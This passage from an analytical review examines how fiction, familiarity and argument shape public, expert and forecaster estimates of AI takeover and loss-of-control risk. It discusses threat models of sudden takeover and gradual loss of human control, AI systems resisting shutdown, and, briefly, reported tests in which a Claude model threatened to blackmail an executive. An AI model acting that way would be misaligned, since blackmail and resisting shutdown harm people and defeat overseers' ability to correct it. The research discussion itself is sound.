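Opposition to a weapon is also an attitude rather than a forecast, and many of the respondents gave moral and tactical reasons for it. None of these studies told people that an AI takeover resembles science fiction and then asked how likely a takeover was. An experimenter could do this by giving everyone the same scenario and mentioning *The Terminator* to only half. The mention would be a weaker signal than a cue that a particular claim is false, so the large effects of corrections on trivia are a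 poor guide to its effect.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) begin their review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI by remarking that takeover scenarios may sound like "the plot of science-fiction blockbusters". They criticize this literature for other reasons, such as that some papers assume machines will become conscious but give no evidence for it. A forecaster can reasonably lower a credence because of an objection like that, but not just because a scenario resembles a film.

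### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Film plots favour sudden AI catastrophes over gradual ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine ends or permanently cripples civilisation, from *accumulative* risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a fairly modest shock sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions might include mass-produced misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses.

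A slow loss of human control is closely related, but it doesn't need a collapse. People could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time until they were no longer able to take them back. This would make a poor film, with no villain and no day on which it happens. The different ways for belief to fall therefore lead to different predictions about the two threats:

| Reason for a lower credence | Sudden machine takeover | Slow loss of human control |
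|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Little reduction, because films supply the scenes | Lower, because the changes are hard to picture together |
| Discounting | Lower, if people trace the ease to films | Little reduction, because there is little ease to correct for |
| Association with fiction | Lower among people who think science fiction is a sign of fantasy | Little reduction, unless people treat all AI catastrophes as one idea |

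So someone could underestimate both threats for different reasons. The prediction about difficulty is weaker than it looks, because the separate parts of a gradual catastrophe are quite easy to imagine. Most people have read about misinformation and about AI replacing workers. But they may struggle to see how these could add up to a permanent loss of control, much as van Mulukom's participants had trouble combining a relative with a colleague's office. The participants were probably right that such details seldom occur together, but the same intuition would be misleading about AI if, as Kasirzadeh argues, failures in politics, markets and public trust can amplify each other.

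Familiarity with the parts of a scenario may also make them seem harmless. People have lived through a good deal of online misinformation without society collapsing. This is evidence that society can cope with the present amount, but weaker evidence that it could cope with much more alongside several other problems.

Definitions can also lower estimates. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events "that is bad in sum". Respondents who use the term this way would leave gradual routes out of their answer even if they found them easy to imagine and very likely. Unfamiliar AI safety terms could also make both kinds of threat hard for some experts to think about.

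Discounting and the association with fiction should have the same effect on belief in a sudden takeover, but an experimenter could test them separately. A blurred or badly written story about a killer robot would still remind readers of a film, but it would be hard to read, so readers would have little feeling of ease to discount. A clear, simple version of Mara's story that left out the seizure of the ports and power stations would be easy to read but less like a film.

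### Charismatic threats

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, predict the opposite, that films make people worry too much about a sudden takeover. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more concern than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both species are endangered. They call Skynet a charismatic threat and climate change an uncharismatic one.

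Their argument depends on distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic causes of worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as ChatGPT's achievements, which they accept are a reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence. An extrinsic cause, such as a well-made film, changes how much people worry without adding evidence. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so extra worry about Skynet leaves less for other problems. Their main example is climate change, but they also mention job losses and AI's energy use. By the same reasoning, the well-known story of a sudden takeover could draw attention away from a gradual loss of control.

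The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much. Agar and Vilaça have no data on how much people worry, and they deliberately don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without both, we can't tell whether the films have pushed worry above the right level or closer to it. They do think a film about climate change could bring public concern closer to the level the threat warrants, even if it adds no evidence.

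Worrying about a scenario is different from thinking it likely, so people could worry more about Skynet than about a gradual loss of control even if they think the gradual loss is more likely.

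## What experiments on the public show about AI risk

A few experiments have tested how stories, arguments, talks and headlines affect what the public thinks about AI risk. Some measured *concern* (how worried people are), while others measured *priority* (how much people want society to do about a risk compared with other problems) or *probability* (how likely they think it is). These can differ, since someone who gives an AI takeover only a 5% chance may still want governments to treat it as urgent.

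Writers sometimes treat people's worry about AI as a measure of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a survey of 402 Americans whose designers used "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as a label for agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". *Effective AI Outreach* presents as striking a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI. But the 22% could all be among the other 28%, so these totals don't show that anyone thought extinction likely without worrying about AI.

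### Stories about a single victim

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues report an experiment on concern about AI risks, with 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story was about a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited them for consistency.

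Reading any of the stories raised concern. Concern was 0.06 points higher after the single-victim stories than after the statistical ones, which was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but small. In a mediation analysis like the one in the caffeine study, how vivid readers found the story accounted for about 0.04 of those 0.06 points. The rest was too small to distinguish from zero, and how controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none of the difference.

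The link between vividness and concern is again only a correlation, since readers who were already alarmed might have rated any story as more vivid. The text of the write-up also says that readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, while a chart caption says they found them less vivid. The text is probably right, because otherwise vividness would have had to lower concern to produce these results.

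The single-victim and statistical versions were not matched, since only the statistics told readers how widespread the problem was. If anything, that information should have made the statistical version more worrying, so the small advantage of the single-victim version suggests that something besides evidence affected concern. But most of the harms were far from existential, and all but one of the stories came from news reports. The exception, a hypothetical story about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the most compelling. A story apparently doesn't have to be true to be compelling, though a nerve agent is also more frightening than a biased camera, so the subject may explain its effect.

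An earlier before-and-after study, *AI x risk in the news*, found that concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people saw an item from *The Economist*. That was the effect of seeing the item at all, not of how it was written.

### Messages that prompt action

Vividness did less well in a test of which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk got the lowest average score. One message in story form, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored low enough to pull down the average for its theme.

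This result reflects people's priorities more than their estimates of probability. Because it is a ranking, some theme had to come last, however much people cared about it. People may rank extinction low because they think it unlikely, or because they think it likely but doubt that a petition would prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. These explanations are all possible, but the message test didn't measure any of them. The researchers also want to mobilize the public in favour of regulation, so they had a practical reason to ask about action rather than how likely people think extinction is.

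### Ten arguments and one about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes four polls that did ask for probabilities. The polls included about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which summarizes them as short lists of premises, so they were much closer to the numbered version of the takeover argument than to Mara's story.

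In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The mean rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates averaged 24% (the median was 11%), and a move from 24% to 25.3% is only 0.07 in log-odds. It is also unclear whether the arguments caused the rise. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would happen about 7% of the time.

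By contrast, the first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Support theory predicts roughly this pattern, but people who had not thought of the counterarguments could also have had good reason to lower their estimates after reading them. The comparison is between separate polls, though, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments.

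The eleventh argument was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, like the others, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third for how compelling people found it and third from last for raising estimates of AI risk, ahead of two of the real arguments. These rankings are rough because the main poll had only about 45 people per argument.

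Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, offered a sensible explanation for how participants in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* rated the argument about music. It was a good argument that AI will help to make music, and participants may have rated it on that basis rather than as an argument for AI risk. If so, the meaning of the other ratings is uncertain too. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate of the risk from 26% to 0%.

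The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but many participants had started well above that. As one commenter pointed out, they would naturally lower their estimates towards it. This could be anchoring or reasonable deference to people who know more.

Estimates rose most in response to arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for instance because AI gives people catastrophic tools or makes events move too fast. Arguments about powerful new agents raised estimates less. This is the opposite of what we might expect if films make robot uprisings easy to believe in, but people who have seen those films may already have included that danger in their first estimate, so an argument about it would add little.

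People also gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they used a slider or a text box, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem acceptable. They changed their answers most often with the slider, which is hard to set to the same number twice. So some of the changes in these polls, in both directions, were probably unrelated to the arguments. "Substantially disempowered" is also vague, and one commenter couldn't tell how bad that outcome would be. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy".

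### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a larger change. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match surveys from before and after the event for 89 of them.

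The main question was how likely future AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised | Lowered | Mean change |
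|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from just two people. The other figures are also rough, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each. A change from 59% to 61% would have counted as a rise of 20 points.

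Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise, since it started at 93%. It ended at 96%. Many people agreed without giving a high probability. Before the talk, 43% of people gave a probability below 40%, and only 7% did not agree that reducing the risk should be a priority, so at least 36% agreed while giving a probability below 40%.

Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little before. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. But rising confidence doesn't show that the reasons were good. In the analysis by Stump and colleagues, repetition made people more certain about trivia without giving them any new evidence.

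The pattern in the table is just as ambiguous, since either good arguments or familiarity could produce it. Newcomers had the most to learn, so good arguments should change their minds the most. But they were also the least familiar with the topic, and in Hassan and Barber's experiments the first exposure raised belief more than any later one.

Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much each possible cause contributed to the 6-point rise between the two surveys. People may have learned something from the arguments, responded to a confident speaker, or given the answer that seemed to be expected of them after an hour in a room with him. Some people also change their answers whenever they hear the same question twice, as the slider in the AI Impacts polls suggests.

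The choice of control group determines which effects of the talk a researcher can measure. People who answered the questions twice without hearing the talk would show only how much answers change on their own. A researcher would have to assign some people at random to read the same arguments as plain premises to separate learning from persuasion, and could have others watch a recording alone at home to measure social pressure.

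The Harvard audience answered anonymously, which will have reduced the pressure on them, but they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the results from people who answered both surveys would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. The speaker was one of the paper's two authors.

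### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

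The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's "capability" to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the scale, ratings rose by 0.31, which was not reliable after correction for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe but probably won't may not know how to answer.

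Hoes and Gilardi recognized that answers to this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years. But the article's main text reports how catastrophic headlines affected these likelihood ratings only for present harms, not for existential risks. The experiments are good evidence that headlines change what people think AI might do, but weaker evidence that they change how likely people think it is. The change may also have been partly justified, because headlines can contain new information.

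The experiments mainly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as Agar and Vilaça's argument about a limited pool of worry would suggest. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that talk of catastrophe could still affect what institutions fund and regulate.

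The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary for the public, quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The article compares people's ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. They rated present harms as more likely than existential risks, but that doesn't show which they worry about more.

### Human-like wording and a "Doomsday" packet

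The same review suggests, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that describing AI in human terms may make speculative agents vivid. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested such language on 815 Americans without a background in computer science. Four groups read seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. One language model group read that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

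Human-like language made almost no difference. For the questions on losing control of AI, the data were about seven times as likely if such language had no effect as if it had one. People read the articles in a single sitting, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure. The articles also explained how products work instead of describing a disaster.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points less favourably on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. Their agreement with statements about losing control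 fell from 3.21 to 3.07, but Hou and colleagues treat this change as inconclusive.

Agreement probably fell because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, including by 0.29 and 0.41 points in the two groups that read neutral articles about language models. Those two groups can serve as controls because the researchers assigned the packets at random. Compared with them, the Doomsday packet seems to have raised agreement by about 0.2 points, though Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison. The confidence questions also changed between the surveys, but confidence rose in the neutral groups and fell in the Doomsday group, so the packet's effect on confidence looks better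 supported.

Someone who gives a loss of control a 5% chance could strongly agree that it *may* happen, so agreement also doesn't measure how likely people think it is. The Doomsday packet differed from the others in its evidence as well as its tone. The blackmail tests, for example, are a reason to trust AI systems less, however a writer describes them.

### Whether anyone has tested fluency

None of these experiments varied processing fluency while keeping the argument fixed. Hou and colleagues came closest to keeping the argument fixed, but they tried to make both versions equally readable, and a test of fluency needs versions that differ in readability. Hoes and Gilardi also kept the style the same and changed the content. Ward and colleagues varied how vivid their stories were, but the facts changed too. The facts also changed in the personal stories that Ashkinaze and colleagues used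 to make distant risks feel closer. The AI Impacts polls and the Harvard surveys asked for probabilities, but neither compared an easier and a harder version of the same argument.

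## What is known about experts and trained forecasters

AI researchers have seen more of the arguments about AI risk than the public has, and trained forecasters have practice turning arguments into probabilities, so both groups might depend less on how a scenario feels. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each person one of four readings.

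One reading came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Another was a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and a third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general. The last, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, left out existential risk and served as a baseline. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", from 1 to 5.

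Concern rose slightly after the readings, but none of them had a detectable effect. Field takes this as a sign that experts have stable worldviews and find it hard to change them. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

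$$d = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{22}} \approx 0.84$$

standard deviations. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, this is a full point on the five-point scale. If the vivid scenario had an effect as large as the average effect of repetition (0.37), the study had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. A reliable test would need about 115 people per group.

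Field also had each person's earlier answers, which makes the comparison more precise. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the smallest detectable difference would shrink to about 0.5. That is still larger than the average effects of repetition and of stories.

The readings also had different authors and made different arguments, so a difference in their effects would not have shown that vividness was the cause. Some participants objected to the style of what they read. One complained that there was no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another disliked extrapolation from a graph. Russell's excerpt was rated the most plausible and convincing, though the differences were not reliable.

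### Experts who know fewer safety concepts

Many of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the term *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea is close to the second premise of the takeover argument. Experts who knew the term better were less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among experts familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

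Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. This is plausible for the off switch, since someone who has never considered why an AI system might resist shutdown is missing a relevant consideration. But experts who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks, so concern could lead to familiarity instead. About ten of the participants were safety researchers, who knew these terms well and were much more concerned than the academics. They alone could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. People interested in safety may also have been more likely to answer the survey, and only about 10% of those invited did.

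Repeated exposure is another possible cause. Someone who has read about instrumental convergence fifty times may believe it partly because it is familiar. None of the self-described experts at the Harvard event raised their estimates after the talk. Earlier exposure may already have had its full effect on them, or they may have already known the arguments.

An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the concept to one group of experts and repeatedly showing another group the claim without the reasoning. If experts are sceptical because they lack the argument, only the teaching should raise their concern. If repeated exposure itself raises concern, the bare claim should raise it too. If the correlation comes entirely from worried people seeking out the literature, neither should. The correlation is small, and knowing a term is different from knowing the idea. Half of the participants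 agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the term for this idea.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much longer test of the effect of arguments. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were specialists, recruited largely through the effective altruism community and the foundation that paid for the project.

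Sceptical and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and revising their forecasts of whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, by 2100. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, the sceptics' median rose by 0.18 and the concerned group's fell by 0.29, which narrowed the gap between them from 5.8 to 5.3, or by about 8%.

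Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so even this small change was not all due to the arguments.

The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. One of the most informative questions was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could operate autonomously and avoid deactivation. A typical pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer should narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

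The groups disagreed more about the longer term. They differed on when AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as very low human well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, a gap of only 0.44 in log-odds.

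This counts against explaining the disagreement by familiarity alone. If the sceptics' estimates were low because AI catastrophe was an unfamiliar idea, 80 hours of work on it should have raised them considerably. Tetlock, who helped to run the project, had earlier found that political experts raised their probabilities after working through detailed scenarios. The sceptics barely raised theirs, although they also made and heard arguments for the opposite side, which may have offset the effect.

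Familiarity could still have helped to form the two worldviews, even if eight more weeks did nothing to them. The first few encounters with a claim add the most belief, and all 22 participants had probably had those encounters years before. In experiments on trivia, judging claims critically also removes most of the effect of repetition, and the project asked participants to judge claims critically. Someone who has spent years among people discussing AI takeover may find the comparison with extinct species natural. Forecasters who have spent years winning tournaments by betting on slow change may likewise find slow change natural, though their wins are also evidence that slow change is common. The institute couldn't separate the influence of explicit reasoning from that of worldviews or other factors, and it left that question open.

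### Open questions and prompted probabilities

How alarmed researchers seem depends heavily on how a survey asks. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers, collected in the summer of 2024, were about existential risk.

The figure is so low partly because the answers were spread over about 50 categories. The largest, malicious use, had only 10.6%. Alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding these three to existential risk would give at most 10.4%, since some answers may have been counted in more than one category.

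In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. According to DailyAI, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question, and the median was 5% or more.

These results are compatible. A researcher could think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to fill the internet with misinformation, yet name misinformation as her main worry because it is happening now and affects people she knows. People's answers to an open-ended question about worry depend on how likely a harm is, how bad it is, how soon it may come and how much they think about it. The answers give no probability for harms that people leave out.

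The two formats can also distort answers in different ways. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so fluency of recall should affect their answers strongly. With a prompted question, everyone considers extinction, but mentioning it may bring supporting reasons to mind, and someone who has never thought about it must still give a number. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain their views are, which is a fair criticism of a single median. But they also take the small share of answers about existential risk as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The question can't show that, because it allowed each researcher to name only one worry.

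One respondent wrote that they worried about people using much less intelligent systems for their own benefit, not about a rogue AI like HAL 9000 or Skynet. The association with fiction might have made rogue AI seem less likely to this respondent, or they might have rejected the scenario on other grounds and used the film names as shorthand.

Questions about policy give another impression. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Some of the difference may be due to two years of rapid progress, but a researcher could also have supported a slowdown in 2024 while naming misinformation as the main worry.

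### How accurate the forecasts were

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction in 2100, but researchers have scored many forecasts of AI progress. Many of these underestimated progress, as we would expect if people discount outcomes that feel unfamiliar.

The largest comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

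| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four surprises all came from the same rapid progress, so they were not separate. Still, the probability of all four happening can't be higher than that of the least likely one, so the superforecasters in effect gave all four at most a 2.3% chance.

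Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest, run in 2021 by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far above their prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

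More recent forecasts of mathematics were further off. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey that asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, a writer who expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

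Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Three-quarters of the 421 gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
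| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

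Some forecasters learned partway through that a new model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-Bench, which made those two questions easier. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high, but it did. So people who took AI catastrophe seriously still underestimated one of the dangers. They also overestimated how much the public would worry.

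### Unfamiliar outcomes or misjudged trends

Dismissing what they can't imagine is probably not the main reason forecasters underestimated AI progress, because in the 2022 tournament they overestimated unfamiliar technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Carbon capture was likely less familiar to forecasters than AI, since very few people have seen a capture plant and many forecasters had probably used a language model by 2022.

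Errors in AI forecasts have gone in both directions too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, found that forecasters on the website Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

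Company revenue is a useful test because there is nothing hard to imagine about it. Forecasters for 2025 nevertheless expected about half of what the companies earned. The survey had given them a figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, and the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. If they multiplied the figure they saw, they expected growth of 3.4 times, when revenue actually grew 4.8 times. The total miss is

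$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \frac{6.4}{4.7}\times\frac{4.75}{3.40} \approx 1.36\times 1.40 = 1.9.$$

So the old starting figure and the underestimated growth rate contributed about equally, and neither has anything to do with ease of imagining.

Todd explains his own errors in a similar way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a change of 0.71 in log-odds, about the same as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81). Someone who treats it as a gain of two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, a change of only 0.20. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

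Forecasters kept underestimating progress even after rapid progress had become familiar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success at the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

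A forecast can also be low because of the question's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The question required official recognition, which comes at least two years after publication. His 2% still looks right, because a solution published in September 2026 can't be recognized before September 2028. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of the other experts and superforecasters, who may have put more weight on the same rule.

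Mayland's account also contains the best hint that feelings play some part. He said he had to avoid letting his sense that these problems are extremely hard affect his forecast too much, because what is hard for people may be easy for machines. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores also wrote that they expected the benchmark to be difficult and did not extrapolate from past scores. They may have relied on a feeling of difficulty instead of a calculation. Such a feeling could also explain some of the error about the Millennium Prize Problems, where there was no series of past results to extend. But Mayland also reasoned from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, and anyone who relied on that record would have given a low forecast even without feeling that the problems were hard.

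Forecasters' written rationales can't show whether they underestimated an outcome because it was unfamiliar, since people often don't know where their feelings come from. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to rate how familiar and how easy to imagine each outcome is before they give a probability, and then checking whether they underestimate unfamiliar outcomes more than familiar ones with equally clear past trends. None of these scoring exercises did so. On the present evidence, misjudged trends explain most of the errors about benchmarks and revenue, but unfamiliarity may have lowered forecasts for achievements without a trend.

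Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the risk of catastrophe, but not necessarily by much. Raising Carlsmith's first premise, that people can build highly capable AI systems by 2070, from 65% to 100% would raise his estimate of the risk only from about 5% to 8%. Faster progress could also affect the later premises, for instance by leaving less time to make the systems safe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with the probabilities they gave for existential catastrophes, so their record so far doesn't show whether the worried or the unworried participants are better judges of the long-term risk.

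## The dispute over detailed AI scenarios

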